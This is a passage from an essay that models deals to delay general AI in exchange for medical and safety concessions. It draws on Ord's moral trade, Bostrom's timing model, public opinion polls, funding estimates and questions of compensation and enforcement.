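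The two sides also disagree about what matters morally. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes deals that are possible only because people's moral views differ. In his main example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor, and each thinks the world is better for it. Ord also counts deals in which only one side gains morally, as when Victoria pays somebody to stop eating meat. A package for delaying AI would be a deal of this kind, in which longtermists get a lower risk of extinction and present people get longer expected lives.

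Ord plots every possible deal on a graph, where each axis shows how good one of the two parties considers the deal. One point is the default, which is what happens if they don't agree. Each party will refuse anything it considers worse than the default, so they can agree only on deals above and to the right of that point. When the launch date is the only issue, no deal improves on the eight-month delay for both sides. A concession adds new points to the graph.

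### Four options in the base example

The table compares present people's best launch date with a longer delay and two packages whose benefits begin on the first day.

| Option | Delay | Present people alive at launch | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both the wait and the launch | Expected years of life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present people's best pace | 0.7 years | 98% | 18.6% | 80% | 1,121 |
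| Longer delay, no concession | 6.6 years | 85% | 10.0% | 76% | 1,075 |
| Longer delay, mortality halved | 6.6 years | 92% | 10.0% | 83% | 1,167 |
| Mortality halved, safety progress doubled | 6.2 years | 93% | 5.0% | 88% | 1,237 |

Waiting 6.6 years lowers the risk from 18.6% to 10%. Without a concession, present people would lose 46 expected years of life by waiting, because about 15% of them would die before the launch. A concession that halves mortality would save about half of those people. With the safer launch as well, present people would gain 46 expected years of life compared with their best pace, and longtermists would still get the lower risk.

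Medicine helps present people much more when they have a long wait ahead. If they launched after eight months, medicine that halved mortality would raise their life expectancy only from 1,121 years to 1,130, since few of them would have died in that time. With a 6.6-year delay, it would add 92 years. Once they had the medicine, their life expectancy would be 1,130 years with the early launch and 1,167 with the later one, so they would choose the longer delay on their own.

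Longtermists could therefore pay for the medicine, attach no conditions, and still get the 6.6-year delay. To get a longer delay, they would have to make the medicine conditional on it. With a 12.6-year delay, the risk falls to 5.3% and present people keep half of their gain, with 1,144 expected years. With a 15.7-year delay, the risk is 3.8% and present people have lost all of their gain. The two sides' interests conflict only between 6.6 and 15.7 years, and longtermists would have to threaten to withhold medicine from people who refused the longer wait. That threat is ugly and not very believable, so the unconditional offer seems more realistic.

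Longtermists might still prefer a long delay without medicine to a shorter one with it. Waiting ten years without a concession lowers the risk to 7.0%, but leaves present people with only 1,023 expected years. Halving mortality during the same ten years gives them 1,159 at the same risk. Adding a concession to any delay, while keeping the same launch date, is better for present people and no worse for longtermists, provided the concession doesn't raise the risk or use money that would have reduced it.

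Doubling safety progress without any new medicine gives 1,169 expected years of life, about as many as halving mortality, with a similar risk at launch. The two concessions also work well together, because better medicine reduces deaths during the wait while faster safety work gets more done in that time.

### Smaller improvements

Nobody knows how to halve the world's death rate within a few years. A cut of 5% to 10%, mostly from wider use of existing treatments, is a more reasonable hope. Doubling safety progress would also be hard. In Li Gan's model, doubling safety's share of computing power speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

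| Package | Preferred delay | Risk at launch | Expected years of life | Break-even delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.7 years | 18.6% | 1,121 | 0.7 years |
| Mortality down 5% | 1.1 years | 17.8% | 1,122 | 2.0 years |
| Mortality down 10% | 1.5 years | 17.0% | 1,124 | 3.0 years |
| Mortality down 10%, safety progress a fifth faster | 2.5 years | 14.6% | 1,133 | 5.2 years |
| Mortality down 10%, safety progress doubled | 3.6 years | 8.9% | 1,179 | 9.0 years |

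A 10% cut in mortality adds only three expected years of life, while a 50% cut adds 46. The larger cut saves more people each year, and it also makes a longer wait worthwhile, which gives it more years in which to save people. Small medical improvements gain little from this second effect.

If mortality falls by 10% and safety progress is 20% faster, both sides still gain a little. Present people would prefer to wait two and a half years and could accept about five without being worse off. Most of that gain comes from the safety work.

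The actual death rate is 0.76%, well below the base example's. At that rate, a 10% cut in mortality would lengthen the preferred delay from about 11 years to 12 and lower the risk at launch from 6.1% to 5.5%. The package would still help, but longtermists would have less need to offer it.

### When the medicine would have come anyway

Ord thinks the hardest problem for moral trade is what he calls counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul wasn't about to become a vegetarian anyway, and even Paul may not know whether he was. A contract can't help, because nobody can check what would have happened without the trade.

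Offering medicine as a concession has the same problem. If mortality were going to halve regardless, present people would already want to wait 6.6 years and could expect 1,167 years of life. Agreeing to wait 12.6 years in return for the medicine would then shorten their expected lives by 23 years, rather than add the 23 years they thought they were gaining. Longtermists would benefit from the coming medicine without any deal, and could spend their money on something else.

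Medical research that AI will soon make much cheaper is an especially poor concession. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, if AI dramatically speeds up drug discovery soon, paying people to search for drugs by hand today achieves little. Providing blood-pressure pills to people who can't get them and funding trials of off-patent drugs are safer choices, because nobody else seems about to pay for them.

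Ord suggests keeping deals short, perhaps a year at a time, because people can predict what they would otherwise do next year better than what they would do in ten years. Governments could do this by agreeing each year on both the spending and the delay. He also warns that offers can encourage bad behaviour, since somebody might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. An AI company might likewise announce a faster schedule to sell a delay. Companies have less reason to do this if the money pays for the public's medicine instead of going to them.

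### When the concession speeds up general AI

A programme for medical AI could also bring general AI closer. If an agreement counts the delay from the day general AI becomes possible, reaching that day sooner also brings the launch forward and leaves less time for safety work.

In the base example, a 10% cut in mortality lengthens the preferred delay by about ten months. A medical programme that achieved this cut but brought general AI forward by a year would therefore increase the risk at launch. Halving mortality would leave a margin of almost six years. Present people might not notice the problem, because the medicine helps them even if they launch early. This gives longtermists more reason to insist on the limits for medical AI. Distributing blood-pressure pills doesn't create this danger.

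### When the money would reduce more risk elsewhere

A 10% cut in mortality benefits present people about as much as lowering the starting risk from 20% to 19.75%. They have so much to gain from a successful launch that even a small improvement in its chances is worth a lot to them.

Whether hypertension treatment or safety research is the better buy depends on how well safety spending works. In Charles Jones's model, spending $300 billion a year for ten years would lower a 20% risk to 19.3%, so a reduction of a quarter of a point would cost about $100 billion a year. Controlling half the world's hypertension would cost $9 billion to $18 billion a year and cut deaths by 4% to 5%, which would benefit present people about as much as $40 billion a year of safety spending. On these figures, hypertension treatment is the better buy. Safety research would be better if the money worked about five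 times as well as Jones assumes, which seems plausible for the first few billion dollars because so few people work in the field now.

Present people may respond to a lower starting risk by launching sooner. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, since people who care only about their own survival accept riskier launches. Medicine leads present people to launch later, so longtermists can fund it without also securing an agreement on the date.

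### When the risk is already low

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. At that starting risk, present people would launch immediately even with mortality halved. A 6.6-year delay would lower the risk to 5% but also reduce their life expectancy from 1,260 years to 1,231. Doubling safety progress alone would persuade them to wait only about five weeks.

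With both concessions, present people would want to wait 3.1 years. They would then launch at a risk of 5.0% and expect 1,282 years of life, more than if they launched immediately. A government that tested each concession separately might drop both as useless, even though the combination works.

If the starting risk is 5% or less, even the combination does not make any delay worthwhile for present people. Longtermists might still want to wait, since they consider a 5% chance of losing the whole future terrible. They would have to offer present people more, or persuade them that the risk is higher than they think.

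### Individual losses and wider concerns

The model averages over everyone, so its results don't show the large losses some people would face. An 85-year-old with a 10% yearly chance of dying can expect 1,120 years of life from an immediate launch, but only 912 if the launch is delayed 6.6 years and medicine halves that chance in the meantime. Medicine would have to cut this person's chance of dying by about 81% to make up for the delay. A healthy 30-year-old with a 0.1% yearly chance of dying gains from the same delay even without the medicine, going from 1,120 expected years to 1,258. The medicine adds only four more years.

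Ord's condition that both parties prefer the deal to the default is therefore much harder to meet for individuals than for the average person. In the base example, present people as a group gain 46 years, but the 85-year-old would be right to refuse. In a fairer package, most of the money would go to the old and the sick.

The model also assumes that present people want only more years of life. A reader of Bostrom's paper objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as a complete guide, but that it might form part of a better one. Most people probably care somewhat about both themselves and the future.

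For someone who cares about both their own life and future generations, a package can work like a trade between the two. In Ord's example, Alex wants to visit Paris but worries about the carbon emissions from the flight. He goes and pays to offset twice the emissions, so he gets his trip and net emissions are lower than if he had stayed at home. Similarly, halving mortality would let someone willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations wait 23 years instead of 11, and launch at a risk of under 2% instead of about 6%.

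### Uncertain risks and launch dates

In the models so far, everyone knows the starting risk. Bostrom drops this assumption in one of his models and has researchers test the AI each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk. The AI fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to launch quickly after good results and wait longer after bad ones, rather than set a fixed date.

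A simple example shows how valuable such a rule could be. Suppose the starting risk is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, and a perfect test reveals which on the first day. Present people would launch immediately in the safer case and wait six years in the other. Without any new medicine, they would on average expect 1,158 years of life and face an 11.8% risk at launch. Real tests would be far less informative, and Bostrom's usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, if an agreement fixes the launch date many years ahead, people lose the chance to adjust it based on test results.

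Nobody can simply choose the date, and Bostrom warns that attempts to delay AI could backfire. Work might move to secret or military projects, and better chips and algorithms might accumulate during a pause, making progress dangerously sudden when it ended. With halved mortality and a 6.6-year delay, present people are better off than under their best pace only if the risk at launch falls below about 13.6%. The model predicts 10%, so they would still be better off if part of the delay were wasted, but not if it achieved much less than planned.

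A pause might also never end. Bostrom suggests that each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may find reasons to wait a little longer, especially if they are neither old nor ill. With halved mortality but no launch, the average person would have 80 years left instead of more than a thousand. A 4% chance that the launch never happens would cancel everything present people gain from halved mortality and a 6.6-year delay.

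## Who would accept, pay for and enforce the deal

Most Americans already want AI to develop more slowly, although nobody has offered them anything in return. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) wanted a slower pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the overall figures at 63% and 2% in February.

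People who already prefer a delay don't need persuading. But the pollsters didn't mention anything respondents would have to give up, and some answers might change if a delay meant waiting longer for a cancer drug.

### What people say about the trade-off

Other surveys did mention a downside of slower development, at least in general terms. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Gallup found that only 9% would put speed first if it meant weaker rules on safety and data security. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development.

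In the poll that Axios reports, 91% of baby boomers preferred slower AI, compared with 63% of millennials. The timing model predicts the reverse: old people should be in the greatest hurry, because they are the least likely to survive a delay. Perhaps few of the boomers thought of medical breakthroughs when they answered. They may also doubt that AI will lengthen their lives, or care more about their grandchildren's lives. If they weren't thinking of medicine, their support for a delay could fall quickly once a treatment for Alzheimer's disease looked close.

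Anthropic (2026) surveyed almost 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, making it the most common choice. When asked what would make AI good for humanity, 27% put slowing it down for safety among their top three answers.

The blog post *my hobby running deranged surveys* describes informal online polls about longer life. About 66% of respondents would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, provided they could change their minds. Only 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad one. Many people therefore seem to want what general AI might give them but oppose building it.

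Public support for longer life depends heavily on how pollsters describe it. When Pew Research Center asked in 2013 about treatments that would let the average person live to at least 120, 51% said they would be bad for society and 41% said they would be good. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports that 61% would stop their own ageing at a chosen age if they could. But 64% would accept a shorter life if it spared them physical and mental decline, and only 9% saw ageing as a medical condition that science should try to treat. A government would probably win more support by offering healthier old age than very long life.

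Persuading people to accept preservation would be harder. In the informal polls, 27% favoured being preserved for later revival and 46% opposed it. If 27% of dying people took part, teams preserved 90% of them well, and those people had a 25% chance of revival, the recovery share would be about 6%. In the base example, that would raise the break-even delay from eight months to about two years.

Emma Pierson, a professor who uses AI in medical research, has more at stake than most people who answer polls. She carries a mutation that gives women a one in four chance of breast cancer by 40. In June 2026, soon after surgeons removed her ovaries, she wrote an essay in The Atlantic called *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. Amodei, once her mentor, has predicted that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95%. She hopes for delays anyway, because she thinks institutions aren't ready for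 such powerful systems. She also doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, because researchers have limited data and trials take years. So she isn't giving up a cure she expects to get, and someone with the same mutation who believed Amodei might choose differently.

### Stated wishes and expected years of life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Bostrom's model leaves out most of what people care about. He imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects most people to find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He calls it paternalism to defend the model by saying that people are confused about their own interests. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

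Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the online discussion of his paper. He wrote that the patient in his surgery analogy presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can help with it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that the calculation matches what people want.

Others in that discussion disagreed about whether people's behaviour shows their priorities. One participant pointed out that people are having fewer children, discount the future heavily in their finances and keep burning cheap fossil fuels. His opponent replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom thought governments still came closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people, and might be harming future generations by running up debt.

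A 2019 study by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues suggests that people's views on how bad human extinction would be are not very settled. When asked plainly, most participants did not consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed most people. Many more considered it uniquely bad when told to imagine that humanity would otherwise have a long and very good future.

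Self-interest may be enough to explain the polls, without concern for the future. At 2019 death rates, a 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before 45. If he thinks AI is more dangerous than that, and that twenty years of safety work would remove most of the danger, he has a selfish reason to wait.

Häggström's consent rule doesn't protect the minority who would lose from waiting. A healthy majority could vote for a ten-year delay knowing that most of the harm would fall on patients with terminal illnesses. Those patients have the best claim to a concession, even if a government could win the vote without them. Concessions might also help keep the majority's support as the wait goes on. They would do little to win over President Trump, who opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence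 is developing too fast*).

### Who could pay

If longtermists want a longer delay than present people do, it seems natural that longtermists should pay for it. They have enough money for research but not for a worldwide programme. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder with close ties to longtermism. By late 2025 it had given away more than $4 billion, much of it to other causes. That sum would fund about three to five months of a programme to control half the world's hypertension.

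| Concession | Approximate cost | Who could pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The TAME trial of metformin | $45–70 million in total | A single donor |
| Government testing of AI models | $84 million a year | Congress |
| Controlling half the world's hypertension | $9–18 billion a year | Governments, or the largest foundations for a few years |
| Preserving everyone who dies, at $1,200 each | $74 billion a year | Governments |
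| Safety spending of 1% of American GDP | $300 billion a year | Governments and AI companies |
| $1,000 a year for every American | $350 billion a year | The federal government |

Anthropic's seven founders may soon have much more to give than earlier longtermist donors. They have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which came to tens of billions of dollars at the company's valuation in early 2026. They have not promised it to longtermist causes, but $40 billion would pay for the hypertension programme for two to four years. A long delay would probably reduce the value of their shares, so donors who wanted to pay for one would need to sell many of their shares before it began.

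AI companies can supply some things that donors can't buy, such as computing power for safety research and access to unreleased models. Governments can require companies to provide these, and only governments can change the rules for clinical trials or run health services. Longtermist donors would probably achieve most by paying for neglected trials and for a health programme in its first regions, then asking governments to take over.

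The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has initially committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. In March 2026 the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including some on jobs and community programmes, and later reported that it was well on its way. $1 billion could pay for many trials like TAME, but for less than six weeks of the hypertension programme. Biohub, the research organisation funded by Priscilla Chan and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, also spends roughly $1 billion a year on biology and AI.

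Neither organisation presents its spending as compensation for a slower pace. The OpenAI Foundation says its work helps society benefit and prepare as AI advances. It also owned about a quarter of OpenAI after the company restructured in 2025, so a delay would probably leave it with less to give. If it spends the money whatever the pace, present people gain nothing extra by agreeing to wait.

Future generations would benefit most from a safer launch, but they can't contribute now. Governments could pass part of the bill to them by borrowing. The philosopher John Broome has suggested something similar for climate change, where present people could cut emissions and make up for the sacrifice by leaving less wealth to their descendants. This should work even better for AI. Nobody would be left to repay the debt if the launch killed everyone, but a society that launches AI successfully should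 be rich enough to repay it easily.

The hypertension programme would cost at most about 1% of what the American federal government borrows each year. The obstacle is getting voters to agree to spend it, mostly on people in other countries. The United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, in 2025.

### Possible compensation and actual compensation

Economists have two common tests for policies that help some people and hurt others. A policy passes the Pareto test if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never actually pay them.

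Suppose a five-year delay lowers the risk of dying at launch from 20% to 11.8%, and better medicine cuts the current death rate by a tenth. About 280 million people die during the delay, but the expected number of present people who survive both the wait and the launch rises from 6.56 billion to 6.99 billion. If lives could be transferred like money, the winners could compensate the losers and have more than 400 million lives left over.

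If the risk is low enough, a delay fails even this weaker test. In another online debate, an opponent of a pause assumed that waiting ten years would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. He estimated that about 680 million people would die in that time, while the lower risk would save an expected 82 million. No payment among present people could make up for that difference.

People can't transfer years of life to each other, so winners would normally compensate losers with money. This works for small risks. American agencies value preventing a death at $11.5 million, a figure based largely on how much extra pay people want for slightly more dangerous jobs. But as Broome pointed out in 1978, no finite sum would compensate most people for a death they knew was coming.

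A delay can still pass the Pareto test if people judge it before they know who will die during it. In the base example, everybody has the same death rate. If medicine halves that rate, everyone can expect to live longer with a 6.6-year delay than with an early launch. Each person therefore has a reason to agree, even though about 8% of them will die before the launch.

Many people already know that they will probably die during the delay. A patient with six months to live gains almost nothing from a lower risk in year five, and the medicine may come too late. The average person's gain could in theory be used to compensate this patient, but the patient never receives it.

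The US already compensates some people harmed by a beneficial policy. Its National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, funded by a small tax on vaccines, pays $250,000 to the family of someone killed by a covered vaccine. A similar fund for delaying general AI would have to pay for every death, because nobody could show which ones general AI would have prevented. Paying $250,000 for each of the 62 million deaths a year would cost $15.5 trillion, or about 13% of world output.

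Governments could afford more modest help for the dying, such as better pain relief, preservation for those who want it, and earlier access to experimental drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration already approves nearly all requests to use such drugs outside trials, so the main obstacle is often persuading the manufacturer to supply them. A public fund could buy the drugs and cover the manufacturer's legal risk. Some patients would live longer, but most would still lose more from the delay than they gained from this help.

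### Why medicine needs less enforcement than money

In the base example, if medicine that halves mortality arrives three years late, the break-even delay falls from 15.7 years to 8.7 years. A government should therefore start expanding treatment before the delay begins. Health services need those years to hire staff and build supply chains.

Longtermists don't need to hold back the medicine as leverage. Once it lowers people's death rates, they want a longer delay for their own sake, so nobody has to force them to keep their side of the deal. Money paid in advance does little to make people want a longer delay.

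People would need a lot of trust to accept money promised for later. At a 20% risk, the guaranteed share of AI's wealth made a 13-year wait acceptable, but the same share would make only about six years acceptable if people thought they had a one in four chance of receiving it. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 20% trusted the federal government. The company that owed the money might also have become far more powerful by the time payment was due.

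Medical benefits are harder to take back. A later government could stop supplying blood-pressure pills, but it couldn't undo a vaccination, a completed drug trial or five years in which a patient avoided a stroke. If another country breaks the agreement and the delay ends after two years, present people keep the benefits they have already received. The payers would get less delay than they hoped for, so they have more reason to insist on monitoring.

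### Proving that the help is extra

Buyers of carbon offsets often pay for emission cuts that would have happened anyway. In 2016 Germany's Öko-Institut studied the Clean Development Mechanism, through which rich countries paid for cuts in poorer ones. It concluded that 85% of the projects it examined were unlikely to have produced additional cuts.

Health programmes have a related problem, because governments that receive aid may spend less of their own money. A 2010 study in *The Lancet* by Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated that governments cut their own health spending by at least 43 cents for each dollar of health aid they received. At that rate, a hypertension programme with a budget of $18 billion would add only about $10 billion of care.

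Funders could require each country to maintain its previous health budget. To measure what the programme added, they could also choose at random which districts receive it first, then compare deaths there with deaths in the districts still waiting. Random selection has little downside if clinics can't open everywhere at once. The comparison wouldn't show whether the government had cancelled another national programme, so funders would still need to check the budget.

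The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, combined several of these ideas. Its Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991, pays developing countries the extra cost of replacing the chemicals. It typically releases later instalments only after checking that a country has met its targets. Developing countries have eliminated nearly all of the original ozone-depleting chemicals. Replacing a known chemical is much easier than making general AI safe, but paying in instalments as targets are met could work for the health side of a package.

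### When to extend the delay

A long delay is easier to accept if people can review it every year. The timing model gives a rule for each review. Another year helps the average person if safety work is reducing the risk by more than roughly

m₀(1 − p) − m₁

a year, where p is the current risk. With a 10% risk and the actual death rate of 0.76%, the year would have to reduce the risk by about 0.6 percentage points. If medicine halved the death rate, a reduction of about 0.3 points would be enough. For people whose yearly chance of dying is 2.5%, the reduction would have to be about 2.2 points.

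No evaluator can measure the risk that precisely. A practical agreement would need milestones that outsiders can check, such as whether safety teams can find faults that testers deliberately planted in a model. Independent experts seem best placed to judge the results. In Anthropic's survey, 43% trusted them with decisions about AI, more than twice the share that trusted any part of government. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither main American party to do a good job on AI.

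Requiring a fresh vote for every extension would help prevent the pause from lasting forever by default. But a company could then do no useful safety work and wait for the agreement to expire. To prevent this, the agreement could let each company launch only after it had met the safety milestones, while still making governments justify every further year. If a government missed its health targets, it should owe people extra treatment or money. Ending the delay as a penalty for late clinics would expose everyone to an unsafe launch.

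### Health care as a bargaining chip

Many people would object that governments owe everyone basic health care, whether or not anyone delays AI. The World Health Organization's 1946 constitution calls the highest attainable standard of health a fundamental right. In the survey that McKeever describes, 62% of respondents said governments should not fund longevity research until they had guaranteed basic health care for everyone.

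This objection is convincing if a government threatens to withhold treatment. A mother in a poor country might be desperate enough to accept almost any delay in return for malaria drugs for her child, so her agreement wouldn't show that the deal was fair. Longtermists don't need to make that threat, because they can pay for the drugs even if she opposes the delay.

A harder version of the objection applies even if nobody makes a threat. If I owe you $100 and also break your window, repaying the $100 doesn't pay for the window. Similarly, a government that provides blood-pressure pills it already owed people has not compensated them for delaying general AI. The pills would still prevent deaths during the delay. That is a good reason to provide them, and perhaps enough to persuade people to accept the delay, but it doesn't show that the government has compensated people for the harm.

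In the base example, suppose a package cuts mortality by 10%, and half of that cut comes from care that governments already owed. Present people should then compare the package with the best outcome they could have expected from receiving the owed care and choosing the launch date themselves. This lowers the break-even delay from 3.0 years to about 2.6. If governments already owed all of the care, the break-even delay would be 1.5 years, which is how long people with that care would choose to wait anyway.
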